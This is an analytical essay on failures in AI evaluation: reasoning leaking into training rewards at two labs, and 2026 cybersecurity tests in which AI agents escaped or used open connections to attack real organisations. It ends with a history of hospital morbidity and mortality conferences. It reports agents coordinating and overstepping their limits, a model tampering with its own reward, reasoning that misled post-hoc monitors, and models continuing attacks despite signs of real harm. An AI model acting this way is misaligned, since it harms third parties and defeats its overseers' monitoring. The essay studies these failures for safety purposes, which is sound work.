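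Redwood also proposed an automatic test. The tester takes a recorded episode, changes only the chain of thought, and scores it again. If the reward changes, the scorer must have seen the reasoning. Scores from an AI model vary a little even on the same input, so the tester first has to score the unaltered episode several times to measure this variation.

A scorer that receives the reasoning may still give the same score after a harmless rewording. Inserting a confession of cheating would be more likely to change the score. A team could also put a unique string in the reasoning and search for it in the scorer's input, which would reveal exposure even if the score doesn't change.

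Redwood guessed that a fairly reliable process for catching faulty environments before training would take a couple of person-weeks to build. Its explanation of what had gone wrong inside Anthropic, which it called speculation, was that many groups were building environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for keeping the reasoning out of all of them.

### The freeze and the re-certification

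*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which Anthropic published on 31 August 2026, attributes the leak to several misconfigurations in the software that runs the company's training environments. While tracing the leak, Anthropic found other problems in code that had grown messy over time. By the spring of 2026, its teams were producing environments faster than it could vet them. Automated checks flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to judge each flag, and faults were appearing faster than staff could filter or fix them.

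In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the underlying software and wrote a common specification that every environment and reward now has to meet, with technical measures to make accidental training on the chain of thought less likely. The teams that owned the environments used the pause to test and repair them. Anthropic also rebuilt its review process and required each repaired environment to pass a new certification before anyone could train on it again.

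These were corrective actions in the full sense, and the technical measures are the strongest because they don't depend on anyone remembering a rule. The freeze surely took much more than a couple of person-weeks, but it also addressed many faults besides the leak. Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems that included broken tasks, misconfigurations and opportunities for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended), and put them back only after they were fixed. Anthropic had a vetting system before the freeze, but had acknowledged in April that it had not measured how well the system worked.

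The checks still depended on people's judgement. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training longer than necessary. It did not say how often. A reviewer who has seen many false alarms will tend to expect another, and dismissing a flag takes less work than repairing an environment. Anthropic tightened the criteria for dismissing flags and planned to make the flags more precise.

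Rechecking a random sample of dismissals would show how serious the problem is. If one dismissal in five is wrong, checking 14 gives about a 96% chance of finding at least one mistake. This search is much easier than the one for the 0.01% error, because a reviewer only has to look at cases the automated checks have already flagged.

Wrongly dismissed flags can have serious consequences. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic suspects that flaws remaining in its production environments contributed to the 2026 incidents in which Claude models reached real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The experiment makes this plausible, but all 80 of its environments were flawed, while the share in a production run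 is much smaller.

### Accidental grading at OpenAI

When Redwood Research criticized Anthropic, it praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' chains of thought out of the reward. OpenAI later disclosed that it had made a similar mistake. AI graders had seen the chain of thought in some of the reinforcement learning for several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the faulty grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines the disclosure, which OpenAI had shared as a draft.

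OpenAI discovered its own error by building a system that detects training on the chain of thought and running it on past training runs. A similar search at Anthropic in February would probably have found the 8% error, which was much larger than OpenAI's.

OpenAI also tried to measure the damage. Seeing the reasoning made no easily measurable difference to the graders' scores. A measure of how much the models' reasoning reveals to a monitor stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found no effect on this measure. In further experiments, it deliberately rewarded models on their reasoning, in most cases over more episodes than in the accidental training of any released model. The properties of the reasoning that OpenAI examined did not change substantially.

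Redwood judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. To explain the rest, it described a case the tests could miss. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking had mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the attempts the faulty grader scored, and the grader had penalised only those attempts. The model could have learned to stop mentioning it, while its reasoning on everything else stayed the same. Redwood estimated a roughly 3% chance that training had suppressed this sort of evidence.

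In its calculation for this case, Redwood multiplied 1.5% by 0.1% and got 1.5 in 10,000, but the correct answer is 1.5 in 100,000. Redwood had argued that OpenAI's training runs are so large that even this small fraction might exceed the training in most published experiments on the subject. The tenfold error weakens the argument but doesn't refute it, because OpenAI keeps the size of its runs secret.

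The review also led OpenAI to add answers to Redwood's most important questions before publication. Redwood had at first struggled to assess key claims because the draft lacked crucial information. Some of the reassurance still rested on evidence that OpenAI did not share, and Redwood thought that a reader who suspected selective reporting would have no reason to be convinced. METR had been in a stronger position with Opus 4 because it could read unredacted documents and question Anthropic's staff, but it had managed to interview only one employee independently by the time it published its review.

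## Cybersecurity evaluations that reached real systems in 2026

Most evaluation errors distort a score or the evidence behind it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed errors with more direct effects. During tests of hacking ability, AI models had acted against real systems instead of simulated ones.

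Cybersecurity evaluations often take the form of a capture-the-flag exercise. The evaluator hides secret information, the flag, on a machine in a simulated network, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Evaluators often switch off the classifiers, the filters that block dangerous actions in released products, to find out the most a model can do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that switching them off is safe only if the environment confines the model.

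A containment failure is therefore a methodological error, even if the model's behaviour is also evidence about the model. The reviews that followed had to separate the error from that evidence, and Anthropic's first attempt did so incorrectly.

### Three disclosures in two weeks

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate through a service they shared, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

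On 30 July, Anthropic reported that it had searched 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents. All six involved test environments from Irregular, one of Anthropic's outside evaluation partners. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did, because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding with Irregular.

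AISI followed on 4 August with its *Incident Report*, which covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no resulting harm.

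Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures are a poor guide to how often the models would behave this way elsewhere, partly because later agents found and used things that an earlier one had left online, so the runs were not independent.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 acts against real systems during a test, which Anthropic discovers only in August |
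| April | Earliest of the incidents that Anthropic reports in July |
| 8–13 July | OpenAI's agents communicate with one another, and many attack Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its incident |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts to search its records and stops its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 25–28 July | Agents at AISI act against real people and organisations until AISI notices |
| 30 July | Anthropic reports three incidents |
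| 4 August | AISI reports its incident |
| 26 August | METR publishes its investigation of the OpenAI incident |
| 31 August | Anthropic publishes its rules for evaluation partners |
| 9 September | Anthropic reports a fourth incident and withdraws its first diagnosis |
| 1 October | AISI announces that it can resume most of its evaluations |

### How the organisations found out

Anthropic looked for incidents only because OpenAI had published one. By then, the oldest of the three incidents Anthropic found was about three months old. No one outside the company had reported them, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic reached before its report had not noticed the activity. Without OpenAI's disclosure, all three incidents might have gone undetected for much longer.

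Anthropic's routine checks were unlikely to reveal the six runs that reached real systems. It monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but generally it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The six runs made up about 1 in 23,500 of the runs it later searched. If a company reviews a random tenth of its transcripts, for example, the sample has a 53% chance (0.9^6) of containing none of the six.

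Anthropic's staff acted quickly once they looked. On Thursday 23 July, the first day of the search, they found transcripts that suggested internet access and stopped all cybersecurity evaluations. They had identified the three incidents by the next day. On Monday 27 July they notified Irregular and the affected organisations, although they were still trying to reach one of those organisations when the report came out.

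AISI discovered its own error on the morning of 28 July, when its security team received an alert about unusual data leaving a test system. The evaluators began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. But the unsanctioned activity had started on 25 July and gone unnoticed for up to three days. The alert came from general security monitoring, and AISI acknowledged that monitoring designed for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

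OpenAI's response is harder to judge because METR did not investigate how OpenAI conducted its own review or what it planned to fix. METR's report describes in detail what the agents did, but it does not establish how quickly OpenAI stopped them, because METR did not know why many of the runs ended at the same time early on 12 July.

OpenAI's disclosure did not prevent the AISI runs that went wrong four to seven days later. One possible reason is that the two cases looked different. OpenAI's models had got out of a closed environment, whereas AISI had deliberately left a connection open, and none of its agents tried to break into its other systems. A team that took the lesson to be "check that your sandbox (isolated computing environment) is sealed" would have found nothing wrong with AISI's. A broader lesson, that agents under test may act against outsiders whenever they can reach them,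 would have applied to both cases.

METR (2026) also checked its own evaluations and reported in a security update of 31 August that an initial scan had produced no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

### Impossible tasks and missing barriers

Anthropic wrote in its July report that either partner could have prevented the incidents, or made them less likely, by testing every route to the internet before the evaluations began, watching the logs live, or reading transcripts and network records more thoroughly. The prompts were also at fault because they wrongly told Claude that it was offline and set no limits on where it could look for the flag. In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Anthropic later concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

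AISI named some of the same causes. It had no live monitoring built for the exercise, and it had not told agents to leave outsiders alone, because such instructions had not clearly seemed necessary for models with alignment training. (Alignment means that a model reliably acts as people intend, including within the limits they set.)

In all three cases, some agents could not complete their task as intended, or thought they could not. At OpenAI, the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's developers had included these by accident, because it is hard to tell in advance whether a software flaw is exploitable. In two of Anthropic's three original incidents, Claude turned to outside systems after it had trouble reaching its simulated target. In the fourth incident, it did so after it was unable to abort its task. At AISI, some prompts contained a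 mistake that led agents to believe there was no solution within the rules.

Benchmark builders have long known about broken tasks. When no correct solution could pass a SWE-bench Verified task, the only effect was a lower score. When an agent has a day to break into a computer, the same kind of fault gives it a reason to look for a way around the exercise. Repairing tasks won't remove the problem entirely, since AISI found that in some runs agents acted against outsiders even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

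### The search that missed an incident

Anthropic chose the 141,006 runs for its first search because it believed Claude could have obtained internet access in them. It relied on an AI agent for the search because there were many transcripts and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. But the search missed a set of transcripts from other evaluations with internet access. Anthropic discovered the missed transcripts in August, while collecting records for METR, and found the fourth incident in them.

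The incidents happened because people were wrong about which environments had internet access. A search limited to environments that people believe could have had access can miss incidents for the same reason. It is safer to check every record for evidence of a connection.

In its second search, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first pass looked for signs of internet use, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

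Finding the four known incidents again is a useful test of the search, but four is a small sample. A search that detects 60% of such incidents would find all four about 13% of the time (0.6^4). The search's designers also knew what these incidents looked like, and all four came from evaluations by the same partner. Anthropic could better estimate the search's detection rate by planting altered transcripts of different kinds and counting how many it finds, much as Chen planted defects in graders.

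Without the outside investigator it invited, Anthropic would probably have found the fourth incident much later or not at all. A year earlier, METR's questions about Claude Opus 4 had led to a similar correction. In both cases, Anthropic discovered its mistake because it had to show someone else the evidence.

### The withdrawn diagnosis

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation, and its chain of thought regularly described the real internet as simulated. Anthropic inferred that the models had attacked real systems mostly because they falsely believed the systems were simulated. It was also somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models, an internal research model, had stopped once it realised that its target was real.

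On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew this diagnosis, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. It instead attributed the models' behaviour to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing.

Much of the new evidence came from resampling, in which researchers restart a model from some point in the recorded run, change what it sees, and observe whether it acts differently. Stronger signs that the target was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but they did not meaningfully change what it did unless the evidence was unambiguous, in which case it stopped. Weaker signs would be expected to stop it too if it had attacked only because it thought the target was simulated. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown individual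 outputs from the run without the rest of the transcript, were much more likely to recognise that the outputs came from a real system.

The July report listed the internal research model's decision to stop its attack among its reasons for cautious optimism, though it cautioned against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents. When Anthropic resampled that model's run, the model continued the attack in most cases.

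The first diagnosis was more accurate for Claude Opus 4.7. That model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A prompt that clearly stated the limits might therefore have helped with this incident. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended.

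The July diagnosis was itself a methodological error, because it treated a model's account of its reasons as sufficient evidence of its actual reasons. Anthropic had expressed doubts in April about the accuracy of reasoning text, but its staff evidently did not apply this caution when they had to explain an incident within a week.

The diagnosis determined what Anthropic would try to fix. Better sandboxes would address a purely operational failure, but the revised diagnosis also calls for changes to training and pre-release tests. Those tests had not revealed behaviour this severe, and had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no solution within its scope. Anthropic has since added such an exercise.

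AISI was more cautious from the start, saying in its August report that it could not yet be certain when the agents understood that their actions were real. Its researchers then recreated the situation in simulations (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

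Anthropic separately assessed the AISI incident and also judged Mythos 5's behaviour severe, according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026). Newer models behaved better in both organisations' tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two disagree about whether this reflects better training or the models' awareness of being tested. In Anthropic's own recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. The environment was in fact simulated, so the result can't show what they would do on the real internet.

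### Blamelessness and the first diagnosis

A blameless postmortem is a written review of a failure in which the reviewers look for the conditions that made an honest mistake likely instead of for someone to punish. In July, Anthropic wrote that many factors had contributed and that, in keeping with "a blameless postmortem culture", it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

Anthropic named its own missing checks, though it could easily have blamed Irregular, whose environments had the open connection. It investigated together with Irregular and published a week after the search began. Taking responsibility probably helped, because a partner that expects public blame has less reason to share its records.

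It is less clear that the framing made the first diagnosis too mild. Anthropic said instead that it had time for only a preliminary analysis because it wanted to disclose the incidents promptly. A company that sells a model also has a reason, whatever its culture, to prefer blaming the environment over blaming the model. And the July report contrasted the incidents with OpenAI's, which may have encouraged Anthropic to stress how little its own models had done wrong.

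The framing may have contributed by making it seem natural to treat Claude as a participant who had made an honest mistake. In a blameless review, investigators listen sympathetically because people who fear punishment tend to hide what they know. This reason doesn't apply to a model under test. Investigators can rerun the model with different evidence and compare what it does with what it said, and Anthropic learned more by doing this than by accepting the model's explanation.

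The July report also gave less detail about the people involved than a blameless review should. It attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding, but didn't explain what Anthropic and Irregular had each assumed or which of them was supposed to check. Other evaluation teams would need these details to avoid the same misunderstanding. If nobody faces punishment, there is less reason to leave them out, although a contract or concern for the partner's reputation may still make them difficult to publish.

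### An outdated risk judgment at AISI

AISI's error was different because its staff had left the connection open on purpose. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier generations of models, but admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models became more capable.

AISI's own research had already given it reasons to change its agents' access to the internet, but it had not yet done so. In May, AISI reported that the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete on their own was doubling every few months. On 21 July, a week before the alert, it reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

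Granting internet access was normal practice, so an audit of whether staff followed procedure would not have caught the problem. The practice had become riskier over time, much as METR's penalty term did more harm as models improved.

AISI decided to use fine-grained network controls in its simulated networks for hacking tests, as it already did in all its other evaluations. Staff must now justify internet access instead of granting it by default. This makes them reconsider the risk each time, unless they start copying the justification from the previous evaluation. AISI also began auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour.

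AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations for about two months. It announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made the changes it promised in August: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and a reassessment of how it designs evaluations. AISI (2026) added in its later account of the model's behaviour that environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

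### The new rules and what enforces them

Anthropic paused external cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models and resumed them under new rules. It asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to commit to the rules, and it follows them itself. Some of the rules work through software, while others depend on people remembering to carry them out.

| Requirement | Fault it addresses | Enforced by software | Depends on people |
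|---|---|---|---|
| No internet access by default, and a check of the isolation before every evaluation | Open connection in Irregular's environments | The block on outside connections, once somebody has set it up | Running the check every time |
| Confirmation that each task is solvable | Tasks that agents could not complete as intended | Nothing in the rule itself | Solving the task or running a known solution, and doing so again after changes |
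| Scope stated as instructions | False or missing statements about limits | Nothing, since a model can ignore an instruction | Writing correct limits for each exercise |
| Live monitoring of reasoning, actions and network traffic | Long runs that nobody watched | Detection of actions outside the scope | Connecting the monitor, telling it the scope and answering its alerts |

The check on isolation would be easy to automate. A short program could try to reach several outside addresses from inside the sandbox and block the evaluation if any of them responded. Otherwise, someone has to remember to do the check before every evaluation. Anthropic also wants partners to have the model look for ways out of the sandbox beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access.

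Anthropic recommends setting scope by telling the model "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". If somebody leaves a connection open, the first is still a valid instruction, but the second is false, and a model that believes it may conclude that everything it can reach is simulated.

Such instructions help some models more than others. In July, Anthropic thought that a clear statement of scope would probably have prevented the incidents. The later experiments support this for Opus 4.7 but give less reason for confidence in Mythos 5, which was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time in one recreated exercise. Two newer models engaged in the behaviours under study about 30% of the time. *Securing AI testing environments*, which the Australian government released on 12 November, likewise cautions against relying solely on prompts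 or a model's built-in safeguards, and it advises organisations to test their emergency shutdown procedures.

Live monitoring is the second strongest of the four requirements, after isolation, because it can still work when the other measures have failed. There was plenty of time for it in Anthropic's incidents, where each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours. For its own evaluations, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person.

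As an effectiveness check, Anthropic then tested its monitors on the recorded incidents. The live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A second set, which read the chain of thought after a run, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. The July diagnosis had failed for much the same reason, since it also relied on the model's statements. Anthropic is trying to make these monitors more robust.

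An alert also has to reach someone who takes it seriously. According to METR's security update, in March 2026 an attacker stole one of METR's access keys and used about $600,000 worth of AI model credits over three weeks. The signs did not stand out because staff were used to heavy usage and spurious error messages from large evaluations. METR has since added spending alerts where it could and worked to eliminate false alarms. An automatic spending limit would have made the key safer, but none was available at the time.

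Anthropic found several further mistakes in how it had set up its sandboxes only because it ran automated scans of its recent internal evaluations after the incidents. These were near misses, since models had used some of the mistakes but had not compromised anything outside the sandboxes.

### METR's outside investigations

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigated the OpenAI incident at OpenAI's offices, spending six days there over three visits. OpenAI had planned only one two-day visit but invited them back when they pointed out gaps in the data. They eventually had about 1,300 transcripts with the original reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Much of this was too long for people to read in the time available, so they relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis, which they described as often unreliable.

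METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove any non-public information from the report. It agreed in advance that METR could describe the terms, and METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report noted otherwise.

OpenAI also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and METR made changes in response. In a footnote, METR acknowledged that its decisions during drafting and editing were influenced by a worry about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators in future. It stood by its substantive conclusions. This admission is unusually frank, and it suggests that readers should trust the report's facts more than its choice of emphasis.

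A METR proposal, summarised by The Decoder, had set out what a full investigation should cover. Investigators would examine what the agents did, whether the behaviour came from particular training runs, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. METR estimated that this could take weeks or months. The OpenAI investigation mainly covered what the agents did and why. It did not assess the fixes, so it could not serve as an independent check on whether they would work.

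Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It gives METR access to transcripts from outside the incident period and allows employees to share confidential information. The initial term is eight weeks, and Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as it needed. AISI also planned a METR review and was still working out its scope in August.

Anthropic's terms for other METR work have been changing too. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's August risk report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part of their review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They saw only the internal version of the risk report, and they expected different terms in future. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator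 METR Employee-Level System Access* that in October Anthropic gave METR staff access to internal systems similar to an employee's. Under this arrangement, Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's reports.

Since September, METR's president has testified to the US Senate about the OpenAI incident, and in October METR reported that two researchers had found several new weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. But by 23 November, about eleven weeks after Anthropic announced its agreement with METR, METR had listed no report on the Anthropic or AISI incidents. Anthropic's revised diagnosis of its incidents therefore still rests on its own analysis. AISI's research on Mythos 5 supports the diagnosis, but that research concerned a different incident.

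## Morbidity and mortality conferences in hospitals

Many hospital departments review their failures on a fixed schedule, at morbidity and mortality conferences usually held every week or month. Doctors discuss patients who died or suffered complications and ask what they could have done differently. Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI, by contrast, reviewed their cybersecurity evaluations because something had gone seriously wrong.

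### Codman's end results

Ernest Amory Codman, a surgeon at Massachusetts General Hospital, complained that hospital trustees audited their accounts but never checked whether treatment worked. In 1911 he opened a private 12-bed hospital, where he tracked every patient. He described his method in *A Study in Hospital Efficiency* (1918).

Each patient had a card that listed the symptoms, the diagnosis the surgeon acted on, the treatment, any complications, the final diagnosis and the result each year afterwards. If anything was less than perfect, Codman marked the case with a code for the cause. Four codes stood for errors of skill, judgment, diagnosis, and care or equipment. Two more covered patients who had an "unconquerable disease" or refused treatment, and the last was for calamities nobody yet knew how to prevent. His first patient was a 35-year-old man with recurrent indigestion. Codman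 operated for an ulcer, found none, and took out a normal appendix. He coded the case as an error of diagnosis, although the man was well three years later.

Codman estimated that a chief of surgery could review a week's cards for 60 beds in an hour, but he still expected hospitals to avoid the work. Few surgeons had results so much better than their colleagues' that they would welcome a comparison. The analysis was also tedious, it would create more committee work, and nobody wanted to pay for it.

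He also wanted hospitals to promote surgeons for their results rather than their seniority, and in 1914 he resigned from Massachusetts General in protest. On the day the hospital accepted his resignation, he applied to become its surgeon-in-chief, arguing that his patients had done better than his seniors' for ten years. The hospital ignored his application, according to Warshaw (2014), who told the story in a presidential address to the American College of Surgeons.

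In January 1915, Codman ended a meeting on hospital efficiency by unveiling a cartoon in which a goose with its head in the sand kicked golden eggs to Boston's doctors. Many in the audience booed or walked out. The local medical society made him resign as head of its surgical section, and Harvard dropped him from its medical faculty. Later that year he stepped down as chair of the College's committee on hospital standards. He closed his own hospital in December 1917 to help the victims of an explosion in Halifax, Canada, and never reopened it. By 1919 he was deeply in debt. Massachusetts General did not take him back until 1929.

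Russell (2025), in *The evolution of the surgery morbidity and mortality conference*, attributes much of this to Codman's personality and his naive belief that shaming poor surgeons would improve care. Codman himself warned in his book that a chief who judged juniors as harshly as he judged himself would soon lose their goodwill. But even a tactful reformer would have had trouble with Codman's plan. It used the same records to teach surgeons and to rank them, which gave surgeons a reason to leave out honest entries that might lose them a promotion.

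The committee published its first hospital standards in 1917, without Codman. Russell notes that the standards covered staff organisation, medical records and diagnostic facilities but left out the analysis of outcomes and avoidable errors.

### From a public record to a private meeting

Warshaw regards Codman's coding of outcomes as the basis of the modern conference. Russell disagrees, because Codman judged his own cases and published them for everyone, whereas a conference is a discussion among colleagues. Russell instead credits a committee on deaths under anaesthesia that the Philadelphia County Medical Society set up in 1935. The anaesthesiologist involved presented the case, and the surgeon could attend and comment. Taking part was voluntary, and some doctors apparently feared that the audience would think less of them.

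By 1983, the US body that accredits specialist training required all its programmes to hold morbidity and mortality conferences. France has required them since 2010 in surgery, anaesthesia, intensive care and cancer units, according to *Implementation status of morbidity and mortality conferences in Austrian hospitals*.

The University of California, San Francisco news release *Study reviews discussion of medical errors at hospital conferences* (2003) explains that US law keeps these discussions from being used to support malpractice claims. Codman would probably have objected, because he argued that publicity discouraged him from deceiving anyone and that privacy encouraged other hospitals to do so. Privacy led other surgeons to participate regularly, which Codman never achieved, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing what the participants leave out.

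### One case from selection to follow-up

Suppose a surgical team forgets to prescribe a drug to prevent blood clots after a hip operation, and the patient develops a clot in the leg. A morbidity and mortality conference might well discuss a case like this.

Someone first has to put a case on the conference agenda. US surgical programmes had to present all deaths and complications every week, according to UCSF, so a complication such as a clot should qualify automatically. Internal medicine had no such rule. Steel, Janda and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review of Morbidity and Mortality meeting standardisation*, found that departments chose cases for many reasons, including their teaching value, complexity and whether anyone could have prevented the outcome. The most senior trainee chose the cases in some places, and an administrator did in others.

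Conferences that are supposed to cover everything still miss many deaths and complications. Xiong, Johnson and colleagues (2016), in *At the Crossroad with Morbidity and Mortality Conferences*, reviewed 38 articles, several of which compared conferences with a separate register of complications. In one surgical department, half of the deaths and three quarters of the complications in the register were never discussed at the conference. In a urology department, the conference picked up only 25% of complications. An older comparison was more favourable, with 87.5% of the most severe complications recorded. Xiong and colleagues mention vague definitions, too few people to collect data and too little time as possible reasons for these omissions.

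Errors that do no immediate harm are even less likely to come up. Bernstein (2016), an orthopaedic surgeon, points out that a conference will not discuss a surgeon's failure to prescribe the clot-preventing drug until a patient has a clot. If 2% of patients without the drug developed a clot, for example, a team could forget it 20 times and still have a 67% chance (0.98^20) of seeing no clots. Codman coded his first case as an error even though the patient recovered, but a conference that starts from bad outcomes would not review such a case.

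Next comes the presentation. In most of the surgical articles that Xiong and colleagues reviewed, a resident (a doctor in specialist training) presented the case, and a senior doctor often chaired the discussion. Joseph, Garrubba and Melder (2017), in *Informing best practice for conducting morbidity and mortality reviews*, describe a timed agenda that one hospital used:

| Minutes | Item | Who leads it |
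|---|---|---|
| 5 | Reminder to look at systems and keep the discussion confidential | Conference leader |
| 10 | Progress on work from earlier conferences | Conference team |
| 10 | Timeline of the case | Residents |
| 5 | Short review of relevant research | Residents |
| 25 | Key issues that led to the outcome | Everyone present |
| 10 | Choice of work groups to address them | Conference team |
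| 5 | Second reminder about confidentiality | Conference leader |
| 5 | Participants' evaluation of the meeting | Conference leader |

This takes 75 minutes per case. A surgical department with a dozen complications a week can't review them all this way, so it has to choose between covering every case briefly and examining a few in depth. Xiong and colleagues found no data that favoured either choice.

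The participants then classify the causes. Under Codman's system, the clot would probably count as an error of care. Participants today would also consider the team's working conditions. Perhaps the electronic order form didn't prompt anyone to prescribe the drug, or two doctors each assumed the other had done it. These judgments aren't very consistent. In one study that Xiong and colleagues reviewed, surgeons who assessed cases anonymously disagreed so much that the researchers questioned the reliability of peer review. In another, surgical residents rated complications after injuries as more severe than other staff did.

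Finally, somebody has to change the order form. On the agenda above, a work group would do this and report back at a later conference. Many departments have no such arrangement. *An innovative resident-driven mortality case review curriculum* cites a survey in which only half of US internal medicine programmes had a process for following up the errors they identified. Steel and colleagues describe another survey, of 151 emergency medicine programmes, which found that education departments often ran the conferences, with too little connection to the hospital's quality improvement work. The resident who explains the clot to colleagues usually has no authority to change the order form, so the likely result is a reminder to be more careful, which is a weaker remedy than a form that prompts for the drug.

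### The errors surgeons forgive

The sociologist Charles Bosk observed surgeons at an elite American teaching hospital and described in *Forgive and Remember* (1979) how they treated one another's mistakes. Bosk distinguished four kinds of error. In a technical error, a surgeon carries out the right treatment badly, and in a judgmental error, the surgeon chooses the wrong treatment. A normative error is a failure of duty, such as hiding a complication from a supervisor. A quasi-normative error breaks a rule that only one senior surgeon insists on.

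According to the account of Bosk's work in *The Moment of Patient Safety*, senior surgeons forgave technical and judgmental errors as part of the job, as long as nobody repeated them. They fiercely reprimanded normative errors, even bad timekeeping, because they took these as a sign of bad character. Surgeons publicly confessed their errors at the conference and received forgiveness. Russell reports that colleagues shut out those who refused to "wear the hair shirt", meaning to show penitence.

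This code has some logic, since surgeons can slip however hard they try but choose whether to hide it. Supervisors can't watch every patient and depend on trainees to tell them when something goes wrong, so a trainee who hides a complication is more dangerous than one who ties a poor stitch. In AI evaluation, the equivalent of a normative error would be publishing a score while knowing it is wrong.

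One weakness of the code as a way to learn is that it tracks people rather than errors. If five residents each forget the clot-preventing drug once, each is a first offender who deserves forgiveness under the code, but the hospital has had the same error five times. To notice the repetition, someone would have to list the errors by kind.

The other weakness is that forgiveness can keep an error off the record. In an interview for the study *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out*, a hospital staff member described a procedure that a trainee had done incorrectly. Nobody reported the error because the trainee was still learning and the patient was unharmed, so the hospital lost the information. To avoid this, a department has to record errors before it decides whether anyone deserves blame.

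### How often doctors called an error an error

For *Discussion of medical errors in morbidity and mortality conferences*, Pierluissi, Fischer and colleagues (2003) trained nine residents, who observed conferences at four teaching hospitals in the San Francisco Bay Area between July 2000 and April 2001. For each case, the observers judged whether the patient had suffered an adverse event (harm from the care itself), whether an error had caused it, and whether participants discussed the error as an error.

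| | Internal medicine | Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Case presentations observed | 100 | 232 |
| Average length of a case | 34.1 minutes | 11.7 minutes |
| Time spent on audience discussion | 15.2% | 36.6% |
| Cases with an adverse event | 37% | 72% |
| Cases in which an error caused one | 18% | 42% |
| Such errors that participants discussed as errors | 48% | 77% |
| Such errors that they attributed to a particular cause | 38% | 79% |

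Together, these percentages mean that audiences heard only 10 errors discussed as errors per 100 medical presentations, compared with about 37 per 100 in surgery. Pierluissi estimated that a regular attendee would hear seven such discussions a year in medicine and 44 in surgery.

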